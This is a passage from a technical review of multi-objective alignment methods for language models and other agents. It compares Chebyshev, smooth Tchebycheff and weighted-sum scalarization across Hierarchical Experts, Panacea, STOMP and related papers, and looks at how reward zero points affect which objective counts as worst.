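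Chebyshev scalarization reached only a little way into the dent. In principle, each of the ten points is optimal for some weights, but the eleven weightings tried may not have included those weights. A more fundamental problem is that the algorithm picks, at each step, the action whose estimated future rewards have the smallest Chebyshev score. Rewards add up over the steps of a task, but the largest shortfall does not, so the best next action can depend on what the submarine has already earned and spent. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain) handles nonlinear rules by making the decision depend on the time and the reward accumulated so far.

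The weighted sum missed eight of the ten points, but this hardly affected its hypervolume, so a reader who saw only the hypervolumes would not notice the dent. The weighted sum reached 778, which is 97% of the true front's 802, and Chebyshev reached 779.

Shah and Jeewa also ran both rules in Four-Room, where an agent collects three kinds of objects and the true front is unknown. The weighted sum found 12 solutions with a hypervolume of 71, while Chebyshev found 9 with a hypervolume of 49. Evidently, a rule that can reach dents in the front doesn't always find a better set of solutions, even with deterministic policies.

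Dents also arise when resources come in whole units. In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated city-planning problems in which an agent assigns resources such as water and labor to competing demands. They tested trained policies without randomness, so the possible outcomes are separate points, and their objective functions can put deep dents and gaps between them. In one problem, an objective stays at zero until production exceeds five units. An agent trained with PPO and the smooth Tchebycheff rule often produced too little to raise that objective above zero, wasting resources that could have gone toward the other objective. Jiang and colleagues judge the smooth rule more robust to dents than weighted sums, but still limited when the front is both dented and discontinuous.

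Their main comparison does not isolate the effect of the rule, because the competing methods also differ in how they learn. One of them, Pareto Set Learning, had the highest hypervolume on most problems. The PPO agent with the smooth rule had the largest share of solutions that were not dominated by its other solutions, and it held up best on the hardest problems. The remaining failures probably occur because one network has to turn smoothly varying preference weights into outcomes that change abruptly.

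A language model that always picks the most likely token is deterministic, but any dents in the set of average scores it can reach should still be small, because the averages run over many prompts. With 1,000 prompts, a deterministic policy can answer 500 in the style of A and 500 in the style of B, for an average very near (0.5, 0.5). Deep Sea Treasure has a single starting situation, so a deterministic agent cannot split its choices this way, and neither could a deterministic language model tested on a single prompt.

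### Models that cannot mix, and training that fails

The first step of the proof also assumes that the model can represent the mixture. *Panacea* states this assumption in its theorem, and also assumes that training reaches the best possible score for every set of preference weights. Zhong and colleagues call both assumptions easy to satisfy, which seems optimistic. Their method freezes the original model and trains a small adapter, adding the preference weights to each layer as a handful of numbers. An adapter of this size might be able to produce A's style, B's style and a bland compromise like C's, but not a policy that switches at random between A and B. C would then be on that model's Pareto front, but no weighted sum would select it. *Panacea*'s measured fronts were convex, as the theorem predicts, so the adapter's limits may not have mattered much in those experiments.

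Averaging the parameters of two models differs from averaging their probabilities, and the proof does not cover it. The method, often called a model soup, trains one model for each reward and interpolates between their parameters, which takes far less compute than training a model for each set of reward weights. In the Reddit experiment, *SURF* measured a hypervolume of 0.75 for the soup, compared with 3.76 for separate training runs with evenly spaced weights. In its version of Deep Sea Treasure, the soup's points were evenly spaced but below the front. They still covered more hypervolume than evenly spaced weights did (3.10 against 1.83), because most of the points those weights produced were close together. A soup can therefore miss trade-offs that a weighted sum reaches, so its failures are not evidence against weighted sums in training.

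Failed optimization is harder to rule out. The attainable rewards form a convex set, but the training objective is not convex in the network's parameters, so gradient steps can stop at a poor policy. *Finite-Time Convergence and Sample Complexity of Actor-Critic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that finding a Pareto optimal solution is NP-hard in general for non-convex problems, and aims instead for Pareto stationarity, the local condition used in the smooth rule's guarantee. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) gives the same kind of guarantee for a method designed for language models.

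One training rule may therefore beat another on average scores even though both could reach the same points in theory. This affects how to interpret the fronts reported for Hierarchical Experts, which was trained with the Chebyshev rule. If it beats a weighted sum on average scores, the most likely explanations are better optimization, better-placed weights or a model too limited to mix policies. Training the weighted sum with more weightings and for longer would help distinguish these explanations.

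### Scoring averages or scoring each response

One more exception may be the most important for language models. The discussion so far has applied the Chebyshev rule to average rewards, but a training system can instead apply it to each response and average the results. Peng and colleagues call this average the expected scalarized return. The objective in *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) shows that the order makes no difference for a weighted sum, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The order can change the result for the Chebyshev rule, because the average of a maximum is not generally the maximum of the averages.

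Suppose every response from A scores 0.9 and 0.1, every response from B scores 0.1 and 0.9, and every response from C scores 0.45 twice. With the ideal point at (1, 1) and equal weights, the largest weighted shortfalls are:

| Policy | Scored on averages | Scored on each response, then averaged |
|---|---|---|
| A or B alone | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.275 | 0.275 |

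Lower is better, so the coin toss beats C on averages but loses to it on individual responses. With averages, B's good harmlessness offsets A's poor harmlessness. When responses are scored individually, each one from the coin toss has a shortfall of 0.9 on one reward, and a good response to another user does not reduce that shortfall.

The right order depends on what the developer cares about. If the rewards are brevity and formality, a mixture of styles may be fine. If one reward is harmlessness, half of the coin toss's answers score 0.1 on it, and few developers would accept those answers just because the other half score 0.9. For safety, scoring each response is usually closer to what people want.

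It also produces policies that no weighted sum can match. If the starting model can give all three kinds of answer, training on the Chebyshev score of each response with β = 0.1 raises C's probability relative to A's and B's by a factor of about 5.8. A weighted sum never ranks C first, so it cannot raise C's probability relative to both. In this sense the coverage claim still holds for random policies. But an ordinary plot of the front, which shows average scores, would put C below the coin toss and make the Chebyshev rule look worse. Measuring the benefit requires counting individual responses, such as the share that score at least 0.4 on both rewards.

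Training code often averages over a batch, which falls between the two. Two responses from the coin toss have an expected score of 0.35, because half the time they come from the same policy. With 16 responses the expected score is 0.289, still worse than C's 0.275, but with 64 it is 0.270, which is better. The batch size can therefore change which policy scores better, so a paper that doesn't state where it takes the average hasn't fully defined its objective.

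*Panacea*'s theorem applies the Chebyshev rule to the objectives' averages, but its formula for reinforcement learning takes the largest shortfall for each response and then averages. The proof that the Chebyshev version recovers the whole front therefore does not cover that training objective. *Panacea* also found the Chebyshev rule less suitable for reinforcement learning than for DPO, because the rule needs the maximum of each reward, which is hard to determine. In DPO the best possible value of each objective is zero, so the ideal point is already known.

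## Hierarchical Experts: Chebyshev training by reinforcement learning, and its stability

Zhong and colleagues found the Chebyshev rule poorly suited to reinforcement learning, but a later system, Hierarchical Experts (HoE), uses the two together. Its developers report more stable training than with a weighted sum, while several other groups report that the Chebyshev rule is less stable.

*Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents HoE, a method designed to serve any set of preference weights from a single language model. Most of HoE needs no training. It uses the Chebyshev rule only to train the routers, small layers that set how much each specialized part of the model contributes to the output.

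### Adapters, merging and routers

HoE starts from models already fine-tuned with a KL penalty, each on one reward. It subtracts the original model's parameters from each fine-tuned model's to get the changes that fine-tuning made, then compresses these changes into LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters. Each adapter is a pair of thin matrices whose product approximates the change to one of the model's large matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million entries, a rank-128 adapter has about 1 million.

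To make an adapter for mathematics, Li and colleagues dropped the smallest 40% of the changes, kept the 128 largest components of the rest, and multiplied the result by 1.9. With this adapter, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 solved about 68% of grade-school word problems in a test set, up from 26% without it. The full mathematics model solves about 71%, so the compression loses little accuracy. They chose the factor of 1.9 using test results, which probably makes the adapter's score slightly too high.

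Single-reward adapters handle requests that put all the weight on one reward. For mixed requests, HoE can add the adapters' outputs in proportion to the preference weights, but this tends to underperform in the middle of the front. So Li and colleagues also merge the fine-tuned models, using methods that strengthen changes useful to every objective and weaken conflicting ones. They then compress the merged model into an extra adapter for a mix such as equal weights, again without training.

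The routers add finer control because they can change the mixture of adapters from word to word. Each router has one linear layer in each module of the network, which scores the adapters based on the network's internal representation of the text. Li and colleagues train each router for one set of preference weights and keep the adapters frozen. When a user asks for other weights, HoE finds the nearest stored experts, expresses the requested weights as a weighted average of theirs, and blends the routers' scores in the same proportions.

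The part of Hierarchical Experts (HoE) that learns from the Chebyshev rule is very small. With three rewards, HoE trained only 8 million parameters. With two rewards, it had three adapters and one router, added after the evaluation results were examined.

### Moving the inner weights gradually

The paper first gives the router's objective as a weighted sum, then replaces it in order to capture non-convex regions of the front:

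maximize min_i λ_i (R_i − z*_i)

Here R_i is the policy's average score on reward i. This is the Chebyshev rule with the signs reversed, because the reward with the lowest λ_i(R_i − z*_i) has the largest weighted shortfall.

The rule works as intended only while the targets are out of reach. Suppose a user puts a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, and the policy exceeds both targets by 0.1. Multiplying each weight by this excess gives 0.08 and 0.02, so training now concentrates on harmlessness, the reward the user cares less about. The paper's convergence argument assumes that some policy meets every target exactly, so a developer who sets targets to satisfy this assumption could run into this reversal.

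A hard minimum would train on one reward at each step. HoE instead uses online mirror descent, following Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Online Mirror Descent for Tchebycheff Scalarization in Multi-Objective Learning*. The method treats training as the game between a policy and an adversary, and moves the adversary's inner weights a little in each round:

w_i ← w_i · exp( α λ_i (z*_i − R_i) ), rescaled so that the weights sum to one

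The step size α controls how fast the weights move. With two rewards whose weighted shortfalls are 0.5 and 0.3, equal starting weights and α = 0.1, the ratio between the inner weights grows by about 2% a round, and after 100 rounds the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If the two shortfalls then swap, the weights take another 100 rounds to become equal again. A single noisy batch hardly changes the weights, but they adjust late and can overshoot.

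Li and colleagues say they smooth the inner weights with a softmax of the weighted shortfalls, which is the smooth Tchebycheff rule with μ = 1. They then give the running update above, which they credit to Qiu and colleagues. The two formulas differ because the softmax depends only on the current shortfalls, while the running update adds up all the past ones. Mirror ascent on the smooth version of the game would also multiply the old log-weights by 1 − αμ in each round, so that earlier rounds count for less over time. HoE's printed update has no such factor, so even a small gap, if it persists, eventually gives one reward nearly all the weight. In the long run, the update follows the hard Chebyshev rule with a delay.

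The policy's side of the game is ordinary PPO. For each reward, HoE estimates an advantage A_i, meaning how much better a choice of token turned out than the policy's average for that reward. It mixes these into one number:

A = Σ_i w_i A_i

When the inner weights w_i are held fixed, this is the advantage for the weighted sum of rewards. Estimating the advantages separately helps because a prediction of the weighted sum would go out of date every time the inner weights changed. The formula omits the preference weights λ_i, which the Chebyshev gradient would include. If training settles, this omission changes the inner weights but not the final trade-off, since the inner weights stop changing only when the weighted shortfalls are equal.

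Liu and colleagues prove that their method's error shrinks on the order of √(log m / T) for m objectives and T rounds. Ignoring constants, with 14 objectives this is about 2.3 times smaller than √(m/T), the rate for a version that updates the weights by addition instead of multiplication. The HoE paper quotes the rate as log(N/T) for N objectives, which can't be right because it is negative when there are more rounds than objectives. The paper also assumes that each objective is convex in the model's parameters, which is not true for neural networks.

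The guarantee in Liu and colleagues' work also applies to an average of the parameters from all rounds, not to the parameters from the last round. They found that a plain average performed poorly. Their improved version drops any round's solution that another round's solution dominates, and gives its weight in the average to the solutions that dominate it. They tested this version on seven artificial problems and on federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. Training was smoother than when optimizing the Chebyshev score directly.

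### Where HoE's gains come from

Li and colleagues tested HoE on 14 objectives, 6 benchmarks and 200 sets of preference weights, against 15 other methods. In all seven two-reward set-ups, HoE's Pareto fronts lay beyond those obtained by averaging the parameters of single-reward models or by mixing those models' next-token predictions. HoE also beat Rewards-in-Context, which writes the preferences into the prompt, in five of the seven.

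HoE came close to the front of MORLHF, the usual method of training a separate model on each weighted sum. The paper treats MORLHF as a theoretical upper bound. The best front in the comparison therefore came from linear scalarization, and nothing in the results suggests that HoE reached a trade-off that weighted sums had not reached.

The paper also describes the fronts as "smooth and convex", and its appendix says that the set of attainable average rewards is convex. A weighted sum can reach every point on such a front, as the proof about random mixing showed. The paper gives non-convex regions as its reason for adopting the Chebyshev rule, but the fronts in its experiments apparently had none.

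Li and colleagues also tested HoE on two datasets that none of the methods had trained on, using a newer 8-billion-parameter Llama model. HoE ranked first in 11 of 14 settings. The scores on one of the datasets, Psoups, show where it did well:

| Rewards the user asks for | HoE | Best of five other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 3.05 | 1.48 |
| Harmlessness only | 2.25 | 1.12 |
| Humor only | 2.03 | 0.86 |
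| Harmlessness and humor | 1.79 | 0.93 |
| Humor and helpfulness | 1.78 | 1.08 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.02 | 1.25 |
| All three | 1.03 | 1.06 |

HoE's lead is large when the user asks for only one reward, but the choice of scalarization cannot matter there because there is nothing to combine. HoE lost on helpfulness and harmlessness together, the pair with the best-known conflict, and lost on the same pair in the other dataset, by 0.66 to 0.95. It comfortably won the two pairs that include humor, but strong single-reward adapters could also explain those wins.

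Removing parts of the system gives similar results. Adding one router to the two single-reward adapters improved results modestly, while adding one merged adapter expanded the front substantially near that adapter's preference weights. Adding both covered nearly the whole front. HoE still dominated parameter averaging and prediction mixing when it used only adapters, none of them trained on the Chebyshev rule, so most of its advantage over those methods comes from the adapters and the merging.

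One result on HelpSteer, a dataset with five rewards, does look like what a worst-case rule should produce. All methods scored lowest on complexity, but with equal preference weights HoE scored 42.8 on it, compared with 41.1 for Rewards-in-Context. HoE's average was also higher, at 62.1 against 61.1. But when the preference weights on complexity and verbosity rose from 0.2 to 0.33 each, HoE's complexity score increased by only 0.4, compared with 2.9 for Rewards-in-Context. This may be because HoE's only router for this task was trained for equal weights.

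### Linear training that drifts to the edges

The direct evidence for the Chebyshev rule comes from a separate ablation in which Li and colleagues compared it with a weighted sum in reinforcement learning. They found that the weighted sum often pushed the policy far towards the edges of the front, where one reward is high and the other low. They say this led to instability or collapse, while the Chebyshev version trained stably and covered the full front. They describe the results in words, without hypervolumes, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

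The result is plausible, though. Suppose helpfulness is slightly easier to raise than harmlessness. Under a weighted sum, each extra point of helpfulness adds the same reward, so the policy may keep raising helpfulness while harmlessness falls. Under the Chebyshev rule, the inner weight on helpfulness falls as its shortfall shrinks, so training shifts back towards harmlessness before the policy reaches an extreme trade-off.

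A KL penalty also keeps a weighted sum away from the edges, but the router's objective, as printed in the paper, doesn't include one. Reward scale could matter too, because a reward with a wider spread has more influence on a weighted sum. A weighted sum with a KL penalty and rescaled rewards might have stayed in the middle as well. The ablation is therefore reasonable evidence that the Chebyshev rule makes the final trade-off easier to control, but weaker evidence that weighted sums are unstable in general.

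### Why the hard rule makes training noisy

Liu and colleagues say that optimizing the Chebyshev score directly often causes training to oscillate and stagnate. Part of the problem is the kink in the maximum, which exists even when the averages are exact. Reinforcement learning adds noise because it estimates the averages from a batch of samples.

Near the optimum, the weighted shortfalls are normally tied, so random variation decides which reward looks worst in each batch. With two rewards, each may look worst in about half the batches. If their gradients are equally long and point in opposite directions, the correct average step is zero, but every batch produces a full step in one direction or the other. The noise is therefore greatest near the optimum, where training should settle.

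The minimum of several noisy averages is also biased downwards. For example, two rewards might both have a true average of 0.5, with independent, normally distributed errors in their estimates. If single responses vary with a standard deviation of 0.4, a batch of 64 responses estimates each average with a standard error of 0.05. At least one of the two estimates will usually fall below 0.5, and the lower one averages 0.472. With 14 such rewards, the lowest estimate averages about 0.415. This bias is also why the coin toss between policies A and B scored worse in small batches than in large ones.

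The bias is harmful because it varies between policies, growing with the noise. It makes a policy with varied responses look worse than one with more uniform responses and the same averages. Training also focuses on a noisy reward more often than it should. If one reward averages 0.50 with a standard error of 0.01, and another averages 0.52 with a standard error of 0.10, the second looks worse in about 42% of batches.

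Online mirror descent reduces both problems. The inner weights average over many batches, so they do not jump when the apparent worst reward changes. They also come from earlier batches, so for a given set of weights, the new batch gives an unbiased estimate of the weighted sum. The hard rule instead uses the same batch to pick the worst reward and to score it.

Sharing one network among several objectives creates another difficulty, which *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* describes as gradient starvation. A reward that is not currently the worst gets almost no gradient, so the network can lose features it needs for that reward. The reward's score then falls until it becomes the worst, and the network must relearn the lost features.

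### Hard, smooth and linear rules on a robot

The same work includes a direct comparison of the rules. A wheeled robot in a simulated arena had to find objects, stay out of an exposed central area and explore. The researchers trained it with PPO for eight sets of preference weights, with five random seeds each. They rescaled each return to run from 0 to 1 and set every target at 1.05. The table gives the average of the eight hypervolumes:

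| Training rule | Hypervolume |
|---|---|
| Hard Chebyshev | 0.122 ± 0.060 |
| Smooth, μ = 0.01 | 0.125 ± 0.057 |
| Smooth, μ = 0.1 | 0.140 ± 0.079 |
| Smooth, μ = 0.5 | 0.165 ± 0.070 |
| Smooth, μ = 1 | 0.187 ± 0.061 |
| Smooth, μ = 5 | 0.192 ± 0.066 |
| Smooth, μ = 10 | 0.200 ± 0.050 |
| Weighted sum | 0.199 ± 0.066 |
| Adaptive system | 0.291 ± 0.024 |

More smoothing gave better results all the way up to μ = 10, but it helped here only by making the Chebyshev rule more like a weighted sum. At μ = 10 the two are practically the same. With these targets and preference weights, no weighted shortfall can exceed 0.84, so no reward's inner weight can exceed another's by more than about 9%. The differences between neighbouring rows are small compared with the spread, but the trend towards better results with more smoothing is clear.

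With equal preference weights, the hard rule scored lower than the weighted sum on all three objectives: 39.0 against 45.6 for finding objects, 209 against 272 for staying hidden, and 18.8 against 23.1 for exploring. A better optimizer could have improved every objective at once, so this is a failure of training, not just a different trade-off.

The adaptive system beat the best fixed rule by 45.5%. It gradually lowers μ from 10 to 0.05, but raises it again when more than 40% of sampled gradient pairs conflict. The ablations suggest that the improvement is not evidence for the smooth Tchebycheff rule with a well-chosen μ. With μ fixed inside the same system, the hypervolume was between 0.262 and 0.290, depending on the value of μ. Ignoring the conflict signal gave 0.295, slightly more than the full system.

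Gradient projection, which removes the part of one objective's gradient that conflicts with another's, mattered most. Without it, the hypervolume fell to 0.187, below that of the plain weighted sum. The smooth Tchebycheff weights enter only the loss for the critic, the network that predicts future rewards, while the policy follows the unweighted sum of the projected gradients. The 0.291 result therefore mostly reflects how well the method resolves gradient conflicts, and the other rows of the table are a better test of scalarization.

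A second control experiment also favours the weighted sum, but it is much weaker evidence. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hung and colleagues, 2026) introduced MORL-FB, which trains one policy to adapt to any preference weights. On a simulated running robot that trades speed against energy use, replacing the weighted sum with a smooth Tchebycheff rule at μ = 0.1 lowered the hypervolume from 124 million to 100 million. Average utility fell from 7,690 to 6,330, but this measure is a weighted sum and so favours linear training.

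Chen and colleagues' printed formula uses the sign convention for losses, but they apply it to rewards. Maximizing it favours the reward that is already furthest above its reference level, which is the opposite of a worst-case rule. If their code matches the formula, the experiment did not test smooth Tchebycheff scalarization in the usual sense. They also apply the formula to the reward at each time step, so it would not measure shortfalls in total reward even with the sign corrected. The experiment covers only one task and one value of μ.

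### From robots to language models

The robot results only partly carry over to language models. The noise near a tie and the bias of the minimum follow from arithmetic, so they affect any policy trained on sampled rewards. How much harm they do depends on the set-up, and the two set-ups differ greatly. The wheeled robot's policy was a small network trained from scratch, which had to learn to move, search and hide at the same time. It received rewards at every step of a long task, so the critic had to predict far ahead. A fine-tuned language model starts out competent, and a reward model usually scores a whole response once.

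HoE differs even more from the robot study. Its adapters stay frozen, so training the router on helpfulness cannot erase what they learned about harmlessness. At worst, the router learns to use the wrong adapter, which a small change can correct. Gradient starvation should therefore do less harm than in a network that learns every skill from scratch. HoE also changes its inner weights slowly, whereas the robot study's hard rule switched as soon as another reward became the worst.

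The robot study also rescaled the rewards before taking their weighted sum, and PPO's entropy bonus discouraged its policy from becoming deterministic. HoE's printed router objective includes neither the rescaling nor the bonus, which may be why linear training did well on the robot but drifted to the edges in the language model.

A fair test would train the same router on the same frozen adapters in three ways: with a hard minimum, with slowly moving inner weights, and with a weighted sum that has a KL penalty and rescaled rewards. If only the hard minimum were unstable, the speed of the inner weights would explain most of the disagreement. If the weighted sum also stayed away from the edges, HoE's ablation would mainly show the harm from leaving out the penalty and the rescaling.

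## STOMP: smooth Tchebycheff training on fixed data, and the scale of the rewards

HoE and the simulated robot produced new behaviour throughout training, so their training code could measure which reward was lowest as the policy changed. DPO trains on stored responses, whose scores stay the same as the policy changes. A worst-case rule for DPO therefore needs information about the policy from a source other than those scores.

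*Pareto-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning via Smooth Tchebysheff Scalarization* (Bhatnagar, Groth and Madani, 2026) introduced STOMP (Smooth Tchebysheff Optimization of Multi-Objective Preferences), a method for training on fixed data. STOMP is an extension of DPO, derived by applying the smooth rule to the multi-objective training problem as a whole. A simpler method would combine each response's rewards into one number and train on that. STOMP also standardizes each reward according to its observed distribution. Bhatnagar and colleagues tested it on models that write protein sequences, not on chat models.

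### From the smooth rule to a loss on pairs

Suppose each reward has its own KL-penalized objective:

J_i(π) = E[ r_i(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Applying the smooth rule to these objectives gives

minimize μ log Σ_i exp( λ_i (z*_i − J_i(π)) / μ )

A pairwise loss follows in four steps. This is a generic derivation, and STOMP's own loss may differ in detail.

1. The gradient of the smooth score is −Σ w_i λ_i ∇J_i, where the w_i are the inner weights. Each J_i is concave in the policy's probabilities, so the best policy also maximizes the weighted sum Σ w_i λ_i J_i, with the inner weights held at their final values.
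2. That weighted sum is an ordinary KL-penalized problem with a known solution, π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( Σ v_i r_i(x, y) / β ). Here v_i is w_i λ_i divided by the total of these products, so the shares v_i sum to one.
3. For two responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt, taking logarithms and subtracting removes the normalizing constant. The difference h = β log( π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) should then equal Σ v_i ( r_i(x, y₁) − r_i(x, y₂) ).
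4. The logistic function turns this target into a probability p = σ( Σ v_i ( r_i(x, y₁) − r_i(x, y₂) ) ), and the policy trains on the cross-entropy loss −p log σ(h) − (1−p) log σ(−h).

With p = 1, this is the usual DPO loss. With several rewards, p depends on which of them is behind. Suppose one protein beats another by 1.0 on activity and trails it by 0.5 on specificity. If activity has a share of 0.7, p is 63%, and training favours the first protein. If specificity falls behind and its share rises to 0.7, p drops to 49%, almost a tie, even though the stored scores are the same.

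To calculate the shares, the algorithm needs the policy's current average rewards, but it has no fresh responses to measure them on. The standard solution is importance weighting, which counts a stored response more heavily if the policy has become more likely to produce it. The estimates are noisy for long sequences. If the policy makes each amino acid in a sequence of 150 5% more likely than the process that produced the data did, the sequence gets a weight of about 1,500, and a few such sequences can determine the average. The smooth rule then magnifies these errors in the inner weights.

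Bhatnagar and colleagues justify the smooth rule by noting that a weighted sum provably fails to recover non-convex regions of the front. For policies that sample their outputs, the front of average rewards has no such regions, so the rule's contribution is to find the weights v_i in step 2. Besides good averages, a protein laboratory may need single sequences that are both active and specific. A rule applied to averages gives a balanced sequence no more credit than the weighted sum of its rewards.

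### Results on protein models

A protein language model generates a chain of amino acids one at a time, much as a chat model generates words. Bhatnagar and colleagues aligned each of three such models with three laboratory datasets of protein fitness, which record how well variants of a protein performed. The datasets covered DHFR, an enzyme that cells need to make DNA; PbrR, a bacterial protein that detects lead; and α-amylase, which breaks down starch.

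Laboratory data of this kind suit a pairwise loss. The variants usually belong to one protein, so any two can be paired, and 1,000 measured variants give 499,500 pairs. The scores are also measurements rather than predictions from a reward model.

STOMP had a higher hypervolume than state-of-the-art baselines in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. This held for both off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's scores from the stored data, and generative evaluation, which uses new sequences sampled from the policy. A method compared with one equally good rival would win at least eight of nine independent comparisons only about 2% of the time. These nine are not independent, because each dataset appears three times, but luck is still an unlikely explanation.

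The hypervolumes themselves, 51.9 for DHFR, 14.61 for PbrR and 144.1 for α-amylase, are not comparable between proteins.

It is harder to tell which part of STOMP produced the improvement, because standardizing the rewards can also help a weighted sum. Comparing STOMP with a weighted sum of the same standardized rewards, using tuned weights and the same pairwise loss, would isolate the effect of the smooth rule. Without that comparison, the results from the nine settings are good evidence for STOMP as a whole but weaker evidence for smooth Tchebycheff scalarization.

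In *ST-PARM*, Yin and Shen also use the smooth rule on proteins, but they steer a frozen model during generation. They warn that learning from pairs with a definite winner can amplify noise when the evaluators are uncertain. The probability p in step 4 reduces this problem because a pair with nearly equal scores gets a target near 50%.

Evidence from small-molecule design is much less favourable to the unsmoothed rule. *The impact of reward scalarization and weight scheduling on optimization dynamics* compares a sum, a product and Chebyshev scalarization in reinforcement learning for two design targets. On both targets, the Chebyshev rule produced a hypervolume near zero and little improvement in reward. Its molecules were structurally varied but did not meet the objectives. On the harder target, which had three objectives, the sum reached a higher reward and hypervolume than the product,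 although it increasingly generated near-copies of the same molecules.

The Chebyshev rule probably failed partly because most early molecules do badly on at least one objective. If that objective's score hardly changes between molecules, the rule gives the policy almost nothing to learn from, even when the other two scores improve, whereas a sum rewards those improvements. STOMP starts from measured variants and uses a smoothed rule, so this problem may affect it less.

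### DPO experiments on chat models

*Panacea* has the best comparison of the Chebyshev rule with a weighted sum in DPO for chat models. Zhong and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter Llama models on BeaverTails, a dataset of safety comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Each dimension had its own DPO loss, and the Chebyshev version minimized the larger of the two weighted losses, with zero as the target for both.

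They measured how often each model ranked labelled pairs correctly on the two dimensions, then calculated the hypervolume of the resulting front. Sparsity and spacing measure how unevenly the points lie along it, so lower values are better:

| Starting model | Method | Hypervolume | Sparsity | Spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | Parameter averaging | 0.319 | 0.48 | 2.88 |
| Llama 1 | Weighted sum | 0.322 | 0.30 | 2.51 |
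| Llama 1 | Chebyshev | 0.317 | 0.95 | 3.25 |
| Llama 2 | Parameter averaging | 0.318 | 0.73 | 3.24 |
| Llama 2 | Weighted sum | 0.337 | 0.36 | 3.12 |
| Llama 2 | Chebyshev | 0.334 | 0.53 | 3.71 |

The differences in hypervolume between the weighted sum and the Chebyshev rule are small enough to be noise. More surprisingly, the Chebyshev rule's points were less evenly spread than the weighted sum's on both models, even though control over the position on the front is its main theoretical advantage for random policies. The test measures how well the models rank existing responses, so it does not show which rule would produce better answers.

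DPO losses avoid the arbitrary zero point of a reward model because they depend only on pairs. But a target of zero loss creates another problem when one dimension has noisier labels. If 90% of people agree on which response is more harmless, the lowest possible average loss is about 0.33. If only 73% agree on which is more helpful, it is about 0.58. With equal preference weights, even a perfectly trained model would have a larger shortfall on helpfulness. The Chebyshev rule would keep training on the noisy helpfulness labels and stop training on harmlessness once its loss fell to about 0.58. Setting each dimension's target to its lowest achievable loss would correct this, if the developer could estimate the label noise.

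Nair, Singh and Tran (2025) also tried to combine the two methods in a Stanford course project, *Reinforcement Learning-based Multi-Objective Optimization Methods for LLMs*, using a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. Another language model graded responses from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, coherence and factuality, and the students calculated a Chebyshev score from the grades.

They planned to use this score in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, they kept only the half of the examples with the highest scores. In DPO, they added the average Chebyshev shortfall of the preferred responses to the loss. As written, the added term changes the reported loss but has no effect on training. The grades belong to stored responses and the targets come from the best grades so far, so neither depends on the model's parameters and the term's gradient is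 zero.

The project reports no result for Chebyshev DPO. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning won 36 to 38% of comparisons with Qwen's own instruction-tuned model (37.3%), and ordinary DPO then won 36.45%. The Chebyshev version of supervised fine-tuning oscillated and never completed a pass through the data. When the students could not extract a grade from the judge's output, they substituted 0.5, which adds noise to the scores that decide which examples to keep. Given this noise and the limited computing time, the failure is weak evidence against the Chebyshev rule. The zero gradient is more informative because it shows why STOMP has to connect the worst-case rule to the policy's probabilities.

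### A constant can change which reward is worst

STOMP's standardization deals with a problem that the Chebyshev rule has and a weighted sum mostly avoids. Suppose two responses to the same prompt have these scores from a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model:

| | Response P | Response Q |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3 | 2 |
| Harmlessness | 1 | 1.8 |
| Sum | 4 | 3.8 |
| Lower score | 1 | 1.8 |
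| Harmlessness after adding 5 | 6 | 6.8 |
| New sum | 9 | 8.8 |
| New lower score | 3 | 2 |

Harmlessness is initially response P's lower score. Adding 5 to every harmlessness score makes helpfulness the lower one, and the max-min objective then selects P instead of Q. The harmlessness gap between the two responses is still 0.8, so the harmlessness model still gives Q a 69% probability of being preferred to P on that dimension. The sum of the two scores is higher for P both before and after the shift.

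A model fitted to comparisons could have learned either set of scores. Wang and colleagues write the constant as C(x), a function of the prompt x, so it can be 5 for one prompt and −2 for the next. They warn that every non-linear transformation of the reward is sensitive to this constant. Larger models have the same problem, because the reward models described in the survey *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which range from 350 million to 70 billion parameters, are all fitted by the same comparison of gaps.

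Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argues that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly for later optimization. Correct ranking is enough to pick the best of n responses with one reward, but not to combine several rewards. A weighted sum also depends on how far apart the responses score on each reward, and a Chebyshev score depends on each reward's distance from a target as well.

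Multiplying all harmlessness scores by ten distorts a weighted sum, but dividing the preference weight on harmlessness by ten restores the original ranking exactly. Under the Chebyshev rule, changing the preference weights cannot fully undo a shift in a reward's zero point. New weights can restore one particular trade-off, but the ranking of other responses will still change, and a shift that differs between prompts would need different weights for each prompt.

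The problem remains after smoothing. If the target stays fixed, adding a constant c to reward i multiplies its term in the sum of exponentials by exp(−λ_i c/μ). For response P, suppose both targets are 10, both preference weights are 0.5 and μ is 0.5. Adding 5 to the harmlessness scores then cuts the inner weight on harmlessness from 0.88 to 0.05.

### How to choose the zero point

Developers have several ways to put the rewards on a common scale, and they can disagree about the same response. Take response P again, with helpfulness 3 and harmlessness 1, and some invented but plausible statistics:

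| Method | Values used (helpfulness; harmlessness) | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Worse dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | None | 3 | 1 | Harmlessness |
| Standardizing on a dataset | Means 2; −1, both with standard deviation 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Helpfulness |
| Running minimum and maximum | −4 to 8; −6 to 8 | 0.58 | 0.50 | Harmlessness |
| Centring on a reference response | 4; 3.5 | −1.0 | −2.5 | Harmlessness |
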